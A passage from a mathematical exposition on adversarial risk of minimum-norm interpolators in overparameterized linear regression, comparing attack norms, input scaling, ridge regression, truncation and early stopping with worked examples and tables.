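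For the signal the effect is easy to see. A unit θ has an l1 norm of 1 if it lies along one feature and √d if it is spread evenly over all of them. With a perfectly flat tail, the noise part is hardly affected, because its direction within the tail is already random. With an uneven tail, the noise part is affected too. When the features are the eigenvector directions, the weight on tail feature i has variance nλᵢσ²/T², and the l1 norm of the noise is about

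√(2/π)·σ√n·(sum of √λᵢ over the tail)/T.

In an invented example with n = 100 and σ² = 1, the tail has 10,000 features of variance 0.001 and a million of variance 10⁻⁸. The formula gives an l1 norm of about 330. A random rotation of the coordinates mixes the two groups and raises the l1 norm to about 2,500, while the l2 norm stays at 3.2. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the formula's value in eigenvector coordinates is never larger than its value after a random rotation, and the two are equal only when all the tail variances are equal.

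An l-infinity guarantee is meaningful only in the coordinates an adversary can manipulate. An adversary who may change every pixel of an image by α has different options from one who may change every frequency component by α, even though a rotation relates the two descriptions. No choice of coordinates removes the gap between the two norms for all labels. Szarek and Wolff prove that every n-dimensional subspace contains a vector whose l1 norm is at least √n times its l2 norm. Applied to the span of the training inputs, their result implies that in any coordinate system some set of labels gives a minimum-norm interpolator with ‖θ̂‖₁ ≥ √n·‖θ̂‖₂.

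## Does the verdict depend on how inputs and attacks are scaled?

Changing the units of the inputs alters the effect of every attack, while rotating the coordinates alters only the effect of l-infinity attacks. If we record lengths in metres instead of centimetres, an attack radius of 0.1 grows from a millimetre to ten centimetres. Ribeiro and Schön find that extra features protect the minimum-norm interpolator against l2 attacks, while Hao and Zhang prove that its l2 adversarial risk grows without bound. Part of this apparent conflict comes from the choice of units, and the rest from whether the number of features d or the number of samples n is growing.

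### Dividing the inputs multiplies the attack

If we divide every input by a factor η, the closed form gives ηθ̂ instead of θ̂. The predictions and the standard risk stay the same, because (x/η)·(ηθ̂) = x·θ̂. But an attack of radius α can shift a prediction by up to α‖ηθ̂‖_q = (ηα)‖θ̂‖_q, so attacking the rescaled data with radius α is the same as attacking the original data with radius ηα. Ribeiro and Schön state this for l2 attacks as Proposition 12, and the argument works for any norm. It also holds for ridge regression if we divide the penalty by η².

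Dividing the inputs by η multiplies both the true weights θ and the estimate θ̂ by η, so the ratio ‖θ̂‖/‖θ‖ stays the same, but ‖θ̂‖ alone depends on the choice of units. This is harmless for a single data set if we rescale the attack radius α along with the inputs. It matters when η grows with d and α stays fixed, because the attack, measured in the original units, then grows as features are added.

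### How large is a typical input?

The length of an input with d unit-variance features grows like √d, but its largest feature grows far more slowly. Ribeiro and Schön show that the average size of the largest feature is of order √(log d) if the features have tails no heavier than a Gaussian's (Proposition 11). For independent Gaussian features, increasing d from 100 to a million raises the length from 10 to 1,000, but the largest feature only from just under 3 to about 5.

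This suggests two scalings. Taking η = √d keeps the typical l2 size of the input fixed, and taking η = √(log d) keeps its typical l-infinity size fixed. The table shows both scalings for independent Gaussian features with n = 100, r² = σ² = 1 and α = 0.1, the values Ribeiro and Schön use in their simulation. The entries come from the exact Gaussian formula and the earlier estimate of ‖θ̂‖₁, with θ in a random direction. Predicting zero has a risk of 1 in every case.

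| d | l2, η = 1 | l2, η = √(log d) | l2, η = √d | l-infinity, η = 1 | l-infinity, η = √(log d) | l-infinity, η = √d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.09 | 1.22 | 5.5 | 4.2 | 15 | 1,400 |
| 10,000 | 1.02 | 1.07 | 5.3 | 4.1 | 18 | 13,000 |
| 100,000 | 1.01 | 1.02 | 5.3 | 4.1 | 22 | 128,000 |

For the same estimator and data, adversarial risk can fall, level off, rise slowly or grow in proportion to d, depending on the units and the attack norm.

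To choose among these, Dohmatob and Scetbon propose calling an attack genuinely small if its radius is much smaller than the average norm of an input. With unit-variance features, even an l2 attack of radius √(d/log d) is genuinely small when d is large. If every feature has variance 1/d, the radius must tend to zero as d grows. By this criterion, the attack in the first l2 column becomes negligible as d grows, while the attack in the third stays at 10% of the input's length.

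*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) reaches a similar conclusion by considering what a person would notice. It assumes that the perceptibility threshold for an l_p attack grows like d^(1/p), which is √d for an l2 attack and constant for an l-infinity attack. Vulnerability then scales in the same way for every p. The table is consistent with this. An l2 attack with η = √d and an l-infinity attack with η = 1 both change a typical feature by about a tenth of its standard deviation, and their risks level off at 5.3 and 4.1, respectively. Most of the contrast between the two norms for equal-variance features therefore comes from giving both attacks the same α, even though the l-infinity attack is up to √d times longer.

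### An l-infinity attack sized by the l2 norm

The last column of the table combines an l-infinity attack with the scaling that fixes the l2 size. At d = 10,000 and α = 0.1, the adversary can move every feature by 10 of its standard deviations, so the whole perturbation can be ten times as long as the input. With η = √(log d), the adversary can move each feature by only about 0.3 standard deviations.

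Ribeiro and Schön observe that this mismatch produces the most extreme results and is often hidden in the arguments of influential papers. (In their conclusion, they write that ‖θ̂‖₂ decays as 1/d and the attack grows as d, but those rates are correct only for the squares of these quantities.) The weak-features example adapted from Tsipras and colleagues has this mismatch, because α stays fixed while the features shrink. If the adversary can instead move each feature by up to a fixed fraction c of its standard deviation, the largest shift in the prediction stays at c√2 instead of growing with d.

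They also name *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), but the criticism seems weaker for that paper. It argues that many changes, each smaller than the precision of its feature, can add up to a large change in the output of a linear model. Measuring changes against the precision of a single feature suits an l-infinity attack. But the argument requires that the typical weight not shrink as features are added, and the minimum-norm interpolator's weights do shrink when the features have equal variance.

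The appropriate scaling depends on what adding features means. When a camera's resolution rises, each pixel keeps the same range of brightness, so a fixed limit per pixel is natural. Dividing the inputs by √d while keeping that limit fixed would eventually let the adversary turn black pixels white. When an analyst describes the same input with more basis functions of fixed total variance, the √d scaling is natural, but so is an l2 attack.

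### A model with a few hidden factors

Equal-variance features have another drawback as a test case. Clean predictions are often better with few features than with many, so a practitioner might never choose the overparameterized model. Ribeiro and Schön therefore also study a latent-factor model, in which more features do help. The features are noisy measurements of h hidden factors z:

x = Wz + u,  y = φ·z + ξ.

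The entries of z and u are independent standard Gaussians, ξ is independent label noise, and φ contains the weights of the factors. The d × h matrix W satisfies WᵀW = (d/h)·I, which keeps the features' signal-to-noise ratio constant as d grows, so each new feature is another noisy measurement of the same factors.

Ribeiro and Schön simulate the minimum-norm interpolator with n = 200 examples, h = 20, α = 0.1 and label noise ξ of variance 0.1, fitting it in ten runs for each number of features d. Once d exceeds n, the l2 adversarial risk falls steadily both when η = √d and when η = √(log d), to below its level when d < n. The l-infinity risk grows linearly with d when η = √d and stays nearly flat when η = √(log d).

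The model is equivalent to a linear regression, and its covariance spectrum explains these curves. The covariance has h eigenvalues equal to 1 + d/h and d − h equal to 1. The true weights θ = Wφ/(1 + d/h) lie entirely in the high-variance directions. Their squared norm is about (h/d)‖φ‖² when d is large, and dividing the features by √d increases it to about h‖φ‖². If ‖φ‖ = 1, h‖φ‖² is 20 in the simulations, while the interpolator's squared norm levels off near 36.

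If W spreads each factor over all the features, the risks of both the interpolator and the true model grow linearly with d under l-infinity attacks. The squared l1 norm of the true weights is then about (2/π)·20·d in the rescaled units, compared with (2/π)·36·d for the interpolator, and the interpolator's risk is less than twice the true model's. The linear growth comes mostly from the mismatched attack. With η = √(log d), both risks should still rise like log d, but log d increases by only a third between 1,000 and 10,000 features, while d increases tenfold.

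### Reconciling the two results

The following comparison is a new calculation, not a published theorem. It uses the law that fitted noise adds about σ²n/T to ‖θ̂‖₂².

With unit-variance features, T is about d and T/n is about d/n. Hao and Zhang require σ² to be much larger than T/n. If σ² is fixed and d/n grows, this condition fails, and the noise part shrinks, as Ribeiro and Schön find. After division by √d, T is about 1 and T/n is about 1/n, so the noise condition holds. The noise now adds about σ²n to the squared norm. For equal variances, Ribeiro and Schön give the whole squared norm as

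r²n + σ²/(1/n − 1/d).

As d grows with n fixed, this approaches (r² + σ²)n and the adversarial risk levels off. As n grows, with d still much larger than n, both grow roughly in proportion to n.

The explosion theorem does not cover features with equal variance in any units, because overfitting is not benign in that case. The latent-factor model is a better case for comparison. Its critical index is k* = h, its effective rank R_k* is d − h, and its bias is about (h/n)²‖φ‖². If h stays fixed and d grows faster than n, all the requirements for benign overfitting hold. In the original units, the noise condition fails because σ² tends to the label-noise variance of 0.1 while T/n grows. Dividing the inputs by √d makes the condition hold, and the adversarial risk at fixed α then goes to infinity with n.

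The simulations show no such explosion because they keep n at 200. At that size, the noise part has a squared length of about 0.1 × 200 = 20, the same as that of the true weights when ‖φ‖ = 1. The two papers are compatible because the simulations vary d at a fixed n, while Hao and Zhang let n grow.

The adversarial risk also diverges when the attack is small relative to the input. In the earlier example with one strong direction and T = 10, inputs have a typical length of √11 ≈ 3.3, so a radius of 0.1 is 3% of that length at every n. The adversarial risk still rose from 0.22 to 10.1 as n went from 100 to 10,000. It would diverge in proportion to √n even if the radius shrank like n^(−1/4), which would make the attack small in the sense of Dohmatob and Scetbon.

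### More data, less robustness

Ribeiro and Schön point out that in the √d scaling, l2 adversarial performance gets worse as training examples are added. For equal-variance features, this is less alarming than it sounds, because part of the increase in risk comes from the interpolator recovering more of a long true weight vector. With d = 10,000, r² = σ² = 1 and α = 0.1, raising n from 100 to 1,000 increases the adversarial risk from 5.3 to 29.5, but the true weights have a risk of 100 under the same scaling.

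In the latent-factor model the true weights stay the same length, so the damage is not an artifact of scaling. When d is far larger than n, the tails of different inputs are nearly orthogonal, and the interpolator's predictions almost exactly match those of ridge regression on the hidden factors with penalty h/n. The entries in the next table are calculated from this limit, not simulated, with features divided by √d, h = 20, ‖φ‖ = 1, label-noise variance 0.1 and α = 0.1.

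| n | Standard risk | ‖θ̂‖₂² | Adversarial risk (l2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.17 | 17 | 0.60 |
| 125 | 0.040 | 28 | 0.49 |
| 200 | 0.020 | 36 | 0.52 |
| 2,000 | 0.0011 | 218 | 2.3 |
| 20,000 | 0.0001 | 2,018 | 20 |

The true weights have a squared norm of 20 and an adversarial risk of 0.2 in every row. The interpolator's standard risk falls steadily down the table, but its adversarial risk falls only until about 125 examples. Up to that point, the standard risk falls faster than the norm of θ̂ grows. Beyond it, each new noisy label lengthens θ̂, and the gain in accuracy no longer makes up for the added length. At n = 2,000, the interpolator is already worse under attack than predicting zero, which has a risk of 1.

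The curse of sample size that Peng and Yang describe for nonlinear interpolators has a different cause. Their adversary can move an input onto a nearby training point, where the interpolator reproduces a noisy label, and a larger training set puts more such points within reach. With Gaussian noise, the largest squared error among m reachable labels grows only like log m. In the linear model, a single shift along θ̂ exploits the noise in all n labels, so the damage grows like n.

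Ribeiro and Schön say that their result corroborates *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (Min, Chen and Karbasi, 2020). The connection is loose, because Min and colleagues train models to resist attacks and then measure their loss on clean inputs. In their main example, two classes have Gaussian features with means μ and −μ, and a linear classifier has bounded weights. Adversarial training sets each weight to its positive or negative limit by comparing an estimate of the feature's mean with the attack radius. If the radius exceeds μ, the estimate ends up below the radius as the training set grows, and the weight takes the wrong sign. With little data, the estimate sometimes exceeds the radius by chance, so the classifier does better. Against a weak adversary, more data always helps. When the radius is slightly below μ, the loss falls, rises and falls again as data is added.

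Min and colleagues also run linear regressions with a single feature, so there is no overparameterization. With a standard Gaussian feature, more data reduces the clean error when the training radius is at most 0.6 and increases it when the radius is at least 0.8. When the feature is 1 plus a Poisson variable with mean 5, this change happens at a radius between 4 and 7. They suggest that gaps between the integer values protect the Poisson data. A simpler explanation may be scale, since the root-mean-square size of the Poisson feature is about 6.4, compared with 1 for the Gaussian one. Dividing the Poisson range by 6.4 gives roughly 0.6 to 1.1, which overlaps the Gaussian range of 0.6 to 0.8.

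A companion paper, *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2020), proves for two classification models that extra data can widen the gap in clean error between adversarially trained and standard models, and reports similar experiments for linear regression. In both papers, the harm from more data is to the clean accuracy of robust training, whereas for the minimum-norm interpolator, clean accuracy improves and the harm appears only under attack.

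### Where the explosion stops

The noise condition of Hao and Zhang depends on the units of the inputs. Dividing the inputs by η leaves all four requirements for benign overfitting unchanged but divides T/n by η². Rescaling the inputs by an amount that grows with n can therefore make the condition hold or fail. The theorem's assumptions require ‖θ‖₂ to be finite but do not explicitly bound it as n grows, so in some units the adversarial risk of the true weights also diverges.

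Comparing the noise part with the true weights removes this ambiguity. Suppose that all the signal lies in head directions of equal variance λ. Let s = (T/n)/λ, which is roughly the fraction by which the built-in ridge penalty shrinks the signal, and let S = λ‖θ‖₂²/σ² be the signal-to-noise ratio of the labels. Then

(squared length of the noise part) / ‖θ‖₂² ≈ σ²n/(T‖θ‖₂²) = 1/(sS).

Neither s nor S changes with the units. In the example with one strong direction and n = 1,000, s = 0.01 and S = 1, so the ratio is 100. In the latent-factor simulations, s = 0.1 and S is about 10, so the ratio is about 1. If the signal's variance λ‖θ‖₂² and the noise variance stay fixed, benign overfitting forces s to zero, and the interpolator becomes arbitrarily long compared with the true weights.

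To escape, S must grow at least as fast as 1/s. Very small label noise achieves this, and growing top eigenvalues can too. For example, let one direction have variance n and a true weight of 1, let T = n with the tail spread over far more than n directions, and let σ² = 1. The bias is about 1/n and the standard risk tends to zero, but the squared length of the noise part stays near 1. The adversarial risk tends to 2α², only twice that of the true weights. Dividing these inputs by √n would satisfy the noise condition and make the adversarial risk diverge, but the true weights' risk would diverge at the same rate.

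The two escapes are closely related, because in this example the signal's variance grows like n, so the noise becomes negligible relative to the signal. A growing top eigenvalue does not by itself shorten the noise part. Ribeiro and Schön also treat unit-variance features with equal pairwise correlation ρ. The top eigenvalue is then 1 + (d − 1)ρ, which grows with d, and the noise part has squared length σ²/((γ − 1)(1 − ρ)). At fixed γ, raising ρ from 0 to 0.9 makes the squared length ten times larger, because the correlation moves variance out of the tail and so reduces T.

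## Can another interpolator, or stopping short of interpolation, avoid the cost?

Many weight vectors other than θ̂ fit the same labels, and an analyst need not fit noisy labels exactly. Another interpolator cannot help against l2 attacks once θ̂ has a large norm. Giving up the exact fit can help greatly, although Hao and Zhang prove that doing so with ridge regression sometimes has a drawback.

### No interpolator is shorter

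Under an l2 attack, any interpolator w has adversarial risk at least α²‖w‖₂², and ‖w‖₂ ≥ ‖θ̂‖₂ because θ̂ is the interpolator with the smallest l2 norm. So if ‖θ̂‖₂ goes to infinity, the adversarial risk of every linear interpolator does too, even if the interpolator is chosen with knowledge of θ.

In the example with 1,000 training examples, one strong direction and a million weak ones, α²‖θ̂‖₂² is 1.01 and the adversarial risk of θ̂ is about 1.09. No other interpolator could lower that risk by more than about 7%. More generally, if the standard risk of θ̂ tends to zero while its norm diverges, its adversarial risk divided by α²‖θ̂‖₂² tends to 1, so no interpolator is asymptotically more robust than θ̂.

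The argument does not apply when θ̂ is short. If the features have equal variance and d is much larger than n, θ̂ is close to zero and predicts badly, so a longer interpolator could be more accurate.

### The minimum-l1-norm interpolator

An l-infinity attack exploits the l1 norm of the weights, so the matching choice is the interpolator with the smallest l1 norm, also called basis pursuit. If θ has few nonzero weights, this interpolator can recover it exactly from noiseless labels even when d is much larger than n. Wang, Donhauser and Yang (2021), in *Tight bounds for minimum l1-norm interpolation of noisy data*, determine what happens when the labels are noisy. For independent Gaussian features of variance 1,

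standard risk ≈ σ²/log(d/n),

with an error of order σ²/log(d/n)^(3/2). The theorem holds with high probability if θ has at most a constant times n/log(d/n)⁵ nonzero weights and d lies between a constant times n·log²n and exp(cn^(1/5)) for some constant c. It disproves a conjecture of Chinot and colleagues that the risk would not vanish.

The decline is very slow. According to the formula, reaching a risk of 0.1σ² requires about 22,000 features per training example, and reaching 0.05σ² requires nearly 500 million. The minimum-l2-norm interpolator spreads the noise over all d features, whereas the minimum-l1-norm interpolator concentrates it on about n of them, where it does more harm to predictions on clean inputs. If θ is zero and d/n = 100, noise adds about 0.01σ² to the l2 interpolator's risk and about 0.22σ² to the l1 interpolator's. Wang and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between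 sensitivity to noise and a useful bias towards sparse solutions.

Although its standard risk falls slowly, this interpolator avoids the explosion in adversarial risk under l2 attacks. With features of unit variance, its standard risk is ‖w − θ‖₂². As that risk vanishes, its l2 norm approaches ‖θ‖₂, and its adversarial risk under l2 attacks approaches the true model's α²‖θ‖₂² (for bounded ‖θ‖₂). An interpolator can therefore fit noisy labels exactly and still be accurate and robust to l2 attacks, given a sparse θ and an enormous number of equally strong features.

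The same interpolator fails against l-infinity attacks, and so does every other one. If w fits the labels, then v = w − θ fits the noise, so Xv = ε. Hölder's inequality gives

‖ε‖₂² = ε·Xv = (Xᵀε)·v ≤ ‖Xᵀε‖_∞ ‖v‖₁.

For Gaussian features of unit variance, the d entries of Xᵀε are Gaussian with standard deviation ‖ε‖₂, and the largest is about ‖ε‖₂√(2 log d). So ‖v‖₁ is at least about σ√n/√(2 log d). This bound grows without limit unless log d grows in proportion to n. Wang and colleagues note that known lower bounds rule out a vanishing standard risk when d is that large.

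They also give a sharper value for the smallest l1 norm that fits the noise:

σ√n / √(2 log(d/n) − log log(d/n) − log π).

For n = 1,000, d = 100,000 and σ² = 1, this is about 12, compared with 25 for the noise part of the minimum-l2-norm interpolator. Choosing the right norm to minimize about halves the l1 norm at this size, but both values grow roughly like √n.

When the features have unequal variances, the minimum-l1-norm interpolator can be much worse. For the million weak features of the worked example, the two formulas give an l1 norm of about 3,000, down from 8,000. But the standard risk rises from 0.002 to about 0.14, and the squared l2 norm from 101 to about 14,000.

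### Other norms and other input distributions

Barzilai and Shamir (2026), in *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions*, study the family of minimum-l_q-norm interpolators. These are of interest partly because common optimizers other than gradient descent favor other norms. In some regimes, for example, Adam selects the interpolator whose largest weight is smallest.

Suppose that the features are independent, with tails no heavier than a Gaussian's. A group of k features carries all the signal, and N further features share a small variance λ_tail. For any fixed q above 1, including infinity, Barzilai and Shamir prove that overfitting is benign if k is much smaller than n and

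λ_tail·N^(2/p)·k^max(2/q − 1, 0) ≪ n ≪ N^min(2/p, 1), where 1/p + 1/q = 1,

apart from logarithmic factors and with the other quantities bounded. For q = 2, this reduces to λ_tail·N ≪ n ≪ N, the familiar pair of demands on the tail. As q approaches 1, the second inequality becomes very demanding. For q = 1.1 it requires N to be much larger than n^5.5.

The proof first fixes the weights on the signal features and asks how large the other weights must be to fit what remains of the labels. It shows that the smallest l_q norm that does this is nearly proportional to the Euclidean length of the remainder. The signal weights are then chosen almost as in least squares, which is why they end up near θ. When they do, the squared l_q norm of the remaining weights is about

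σ²n/(λ_tail·N^(2/p)).

The paper considers only clean inputs, but this formula also matters for attacks because the damage from an l_p attack depends on the l_q norm. If σ² is constant, the first inequality in the condition for benign overfitting makes the expression go to infinity. Each of these interpolators therefore has diverging adversarial risk under the attack that matches its norm. Every other interpolator does too, because its l_q norm is at least as large. For q = 2 the expression is σ²n/T, the law for the noise part of θ̂.

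The case q = 1 is different even on clean inputs. Barzilai and Shamir set the true weights to zero and take one feature equal to ±1 at random and more than 2n·2ⁿ others equal to ±√λ_tail. For a suitable noise distribution with variance σ², the standard risk of the minimum-l1-norm interpolator is at least σ²(log n)/9 with probability at least 1/5. With so many features, every pattern of n signs is likely to occur among the columns of X. The l1 norm that the weak features need to fit what the strong feature leaves of the labels is then proportional to the largest entry of that remainder instead of its Euclidean length, so a few extreme labels can determine the weight on the strong feature. For Gaussian features with the same variances, overfitting is benign.

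This counterexample matters more for the theory than for practice. Wang and colleagues simulated random-sign features with n = 400, and the risk closely followed σ²/log(d/n). At that sample size, Barzilai and Shamir's construction would need more than 10¹²³ features.

### Hao and Zhang's trade-off for ridge regression

Ridge regression gives up the exact fit and penalizes the squared l2 norm, which is what an l2 attack exploits. Write R(λ) and A(λ) for its standard and adversarial risks with penalty λ. Theorem 2 of Hao and Zhang says that for every choice of λ > 0 and every attack radius α > 0,

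R(λ)/(‖θ‖₂²·R(0)) + A(λ)/α² → ∞

in probability as n grows. Either ridge regression has a much larger standard risk than the interpolator, or its adversarial risk diverges.

The theorem has the same assumptions as the explosion theorem, plus a three-part "trade-off condition". Let m be the larger of k*/n and n/R_k*. Noise then increases the interpolator's risk on clean inputs by an amount of order σ²m.

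- Cross effective rank: define s_k = (sum of λᵢθᵢ² over i > k) · (sum of λᵢ over i > k) / (‖θ‖₂²·(λₖ₊₁)²), and let w* be the smallest k for which s_k ≥ n√m. Then w* must be below k*. This fails if the signal or the variances drop off too quickly.
- Slow decay: if a head variance λᵢ is of larger order than the first tail variance, then a ridge penalty of λᵢ must cause a bias of larger order than a penalty equal to that tail variance.
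- Signal-to-noise ratio: the sum of σ²/(nλᵢ) over i ≤ w*, and σ²/(n·λ_w*²) times the sum of λᵢ over i > w*, must both tend to zero.

The proof divides the possible values of the penalty λ into three ranges. If λ ≤ T/n, the explicit penalty is no larger than the built-in one, and the adversarial risk is still at least a constant times α²σ²n/T. If λ ≥ λ₁, ridge regression shrinks even the strongest weight by about half or more, and the standard risk is of the same order as the risk of predicting zero.

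For intermediate penalties below λ_w*, Hao and Zhang multiply two lower bounds. The bias is at least a constant times the sum of λᵢθᵢ² over directions with λᵢ < λ. The squared length of the noise part is at least a constant times σ²/(nλ²) times the sum of λᵢ over the same directions. Apart from the factor σ²‖θ‖₂²/n, the product is a cross effective rank, so

bias · E‖θ̂_λ‖₂² ≥ constant · σ²‖θ‖₂²·√m,

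where θ̂_λ is the ridge estimate. If its norm stays bounded, the bias must be at least of order σ²‖θ‖₂²√m, which is much larger than σ²m because m tends to zero. The slow-decay assumption supplies the comparison with the interpolator's own bias. For penalties between λ_w* and λ₁, the bias is larger still.

Hao and Zhang note that the trade-off disappears if ‖θ‖₂ tends to zero, because a larger penalty can then lower the adversarial risk without noticeably slowing the decline of the standard risk.

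### A slower ridge estimator that is still consistent

The theorem shows that no λ gives both a near-optimal convergence rate and a small adversarial risk, as the paper later states. It does not support the abstract's stronger claim that the two risks cannot both be small for any single λ. The theorem's first term compares R(λ) with R(0), which itself tends to zero, so the ratio can diverge even when R(λ) tends to zero, if it does so more slowly.

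The following derivation, which is new and unpublished, shows that such a slower estimator usually exists. Let V be the sum of the covariance eigenvalues, and suppose V/n tends to zero while ‖θ‖₂, σ² and λ₁ stay bounded. After a rotation and rescaling, the inputs have independent components with tails no heavier than a Gaussian's. Let λ tend to zero slowly enough that V/(nλ²) also tends to zero, for example λ = (V/n)^(1/4).

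Start with the length of the estimate. The signal part is never longer than θ, because ridge regression only shrinks the projection of θ onto the training inputs. The noise part has an average squared length of σ² times the sum of μ/(μ + nλ)² over the eigenvalues μ of XXᵀ. Each term is at most μ/(nλ)², and the eigenvalues sum to nV on average. So the average squared length of the noise part is at most

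σ²V/(nλ²),

which tends to zero. Its contribution to the standard risk is at most λ₁ times as large and vanishes too.

The bias also tends to zero. Without noise, the weight error is λ(XᵀX/n + λI)⁻¹θ, whose norm is at most ‖θ‖₂. Its average squared effect on the training predictions is at most λ‖θ‖₂²/4, because λ²x/(x + λ)² is at most λ/4 for every eigenvalue x of XᵀX/n. On fresh inputs, the average squared effect differs from its training value by at most ‖θ‖₂² times the operator norm of the error in the sample covariance matrix, which is of order √(λ₁V/n) here. The standard risk therefore tends to zero, and in the limit the adversarial risk is at most α²‖θ‖₂², the adversarial risk of the true weights.

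These assumptions are mild in the setting of benign overfitting. V is at most k*λ₁ + T, so V/n vanishes whenever λ₁ is bounded and k*/n and T/n vanish. In these cases the interpolator's adversarial risk can diverge, while a suitable ridge penalty controls both standard and adversarial risk.

The penalty does not need to be very large. If the tail contains most of the variance, the noise part stays bounded once λ is about σ√(T/n). This is the built-in penalty T/n multiplied by √(σ²n/T), the length of the interpolator's noise part. For Hao and Zhang's spectrum λᵢ = i^(−(1+1/√n)), the penalty rises from order n^(−1/2) to order n^(−3/8). Apart from logarithms, the standard risk then falls like n^(−3/8) instead of n^(−1/2), so it is larger by a factor of n^(1/8), which is 10 at a hundred million training examples.

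### Ridge regression in the worked example

The example with one strong direction has n = 1,000, σ² = 1, α = 0.1 and T = 10, so σ√(T/n) is 0.1. The entries below come from replacing the tail's Gram matrix with 10 times the identity and using the exact Gaussian formula.

| λ | Standard risk | ‖θ̂_λ‖₂² | Adversarial risk (l2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.002 | 101 | 1.1 |
| 0.01 | 0.0016 | 26 | 0.29 |
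| 0.1 | 0.011 | 1.6 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.30 |

A ridge penalty of 0.1 raises the standard risk about fivefold, which is still only 1% of the risk of predicting zero, and reduces the adversarial risk more than twentyfold. This adversarial risk is close to the lowest that any ridge penalty achieves here, but still about five times the true model's 0.01.

An explicit penalty leaves most of the noise unfitted, so it works better than adding weak features, which could not bring the risk below about 0.15. At λ = 0.1, ridge regression fits only 10/110, or about 9%, of the noise in each label. The squared length of the noise part is then σ²nT/(T + nλ)² ≈ 0.8, compared with σ²n/(T + nλ) ≈ 9 for an interpolator with a built-in penalty of the same total size.

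An analyst who tunes λ on clean validation data would not choose this penalty, because the standard risk is lowest at λ ≈ 0.008, where the adversarial risk is still about 0.36.

The trade-off theorem does not apply to this example. With T fixed at 10 and n² weak directions, s_0 stays at 11 while the threshold n√m grows like √n, and every later s_k is zero because the weak directions carry no signal. The theorem's conclusion also fails. With λ = √(10/n), the standard risk remains about five times the interpolator's as n grows, so it falls at the same rate, and the adversarial risk tends to 2α², twice that of the true weights. The theorem therefore needs something like its trade-off condition, because without one, ridge regression can be robust while its standard risk is only a constant factor larger than the interpolator's.

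### Discarding the tail

Ridge regression shrinks the tail weights, but an analyst could instead remove the tail and run ordinary least squares on the head. Hao and Zhang say that this gives both accuracy and robustness if the variances or the true weights decline quickly. They object that we generally do not know the eigenvalues well enough to choose the cutoff, and that people who train large models usually do not truncate.

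If the eigenvectors are known, truncation also works well when the decline is slow. Cutting at k* gives a standard risk of about

σ²k*/n + (sum of λᵢθᵢ² over the tail),

and both terms already appear in the bounds for the interpolator. The squared length of the noise part is now about the sum of σ²/(nλᵢ) over the head. By the definition of k*, each head variance exceeds T/(bn), so this sum is at most bσ²k*/T. It is smaller than the interpolator's σ²n/T by a factor of at least n/(bk*), which goes to infinity.

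For the spectrum i^(−(1+1/√n)), which satisfies Hao and Zhang's trade-off condition, cutting at k* ≈ √n gives the same n^(−1/2)/log²n rate for the standard risk as interpolation, but the squared length of the noise part shrinks like n^(−1/4) instead of growing like n^(1/4). So the trade-off in Theorem 2 is a limitation of the ridge family, which has to shrink the signal to shrink the noise, and does not apply to an estimator that can treat the head and tail separately.

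Hao and Zhang's objection is then about estimating the head from data. This estimation is easy when the spectrum has a clear gap. In the worked example, XXᵀ has one eigenvalue near 1,010 and 999 near 10, so the cutoff is clear from the training inputs. Regressing on the inputs' first principal component gives a standard risk of 0.0011 and an adversarial risk of 0.016, almost the same as using the true strong direction. Without a gap, the estimated directions mix head and tail, and the calculation for known eigenvectors may underestimate the risk.

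### Stopping gradient descent early

Gradient descent from zero reaches θ̂ only in the limit, and it fits high-variance directions first. Let t be the number of steps times the step size, scaled so that by time t gradient descent has fitted a fraction 1 − e^(−λᵢt) of the labels' component along a direction with sample variance λᵢ. For the tail's share of the labels, the relevant variance is T/n, so gradient descent must run well past time n/T to fit most of the noise there.

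In the worked example, n/T is 100, but gradient descent fits the strong direction by about t = 5. At that point it has fitted more than 99% of the signal but only 5% of the tail noise. Ridge regression separates the two less sharply, and with the comparable penalty λ = 1/5 it would still shrink the strong weight by about 17%. Early stopping therefore does better on both measures, with a standard risk of 0.0012 and an adversarial risk of 0.020. Tuning on clean data also works much better with early stopping, since the standard risk is lowest near t = 8, where the adversarial risk is only about 0.024.

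Dohmatob and Scetbon prove a general guarantee for early stopping, but they assume infinitely many training examples, so label noise has no effect and gradient descent follows the path (I − e^(−tΣ))θ, where Σ is the covariance matrix. For every l2 attack radius, some point on this path has an adversarial risk at most 1.6862 times the smallest achievable by any linear model. If all features have equal variance, the best point on the path is exactly optimal. The proof compares stopping at time t with ridge regression at a penalty proportional to 1/t, then uses the result of Xing and colleagues that a ridge estimator minimizes the adversarial risk.

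In their setting, stopping early helps only against attacks strong enough to make the true weights a poor choice. The attack in the worked example is far too weak for that, so with infinite data, training to the end would be best. Stopping at t = 5 helps only because it leaves noise unfitted, an effect their theorem does not cover. *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks* covers noisy finite samples in a nonlinear model and proves that early stopping attains the best possible rate for the adversarial risk in that setting.

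The guarantee of Dohmatob and Scetbon also depends on the attack being Euclidean. In their counterexample, two features have unit variance and the true weights are (1/√m, 1). The adversary can move the first feature by up to α√m, but the second only by up to α/√m. Setting the first weight to zero would protect the model and raise its standard risk by only 1/m. Gradient descent grows both weights in proportion, so at every stopping time the model either misses much of the signal or keeps the exposed weight. As m grows, its adversarial risk becomes arbitrarily large relative to the optimum. Rescaling the features to suit the attack before training solves the problem in this case, and also for l_p attacks when the features are uncorrelated.

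The same mismatch appears in the worked example under l-infinity attacks. The table compares the estimators when the strong direction lies along one feature.

| Estimator | Standard risk | Adversarial risk (l2) | l1 norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum-l2-norm interpolator | 0.002 | 1.1 | 8,000 |
| Minimum-l1-norm interpolator | 0.14 | 150 | 3,000 |
| Ridge regression, λ = 0.1 | 0.011 | 0.05 | 730 |
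| Gradient descent, t = 5 | 0.0012 | 0.020 | 400 |
| First principal component | 0.0011 | 0.016 | 80 |
| Strong feature alone | 0.001 | 0.016 | 1 |

An l-infinity attack of radius 0.1 can shift a prediction by a tenth of the l1 norm of the weights. For every estimator in the table except the last, this shift is much larger than the signal, which has a standard deviation of 1. Even the first principal component has small weights on all million weak features, and they add up to about 79. Protecting against such an attack requires setting those weights to zero or nearly zero, which means selecting features instead of shrinking weights.

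Adversarial training still returns the minimum-norm interpolator unless its radius exceeds a threshold. For l2 training in the worked example, this threshold is about 0.03, according to a formula from Ribeiro and colleagues.

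## How far does the result reach beyond linear regression?

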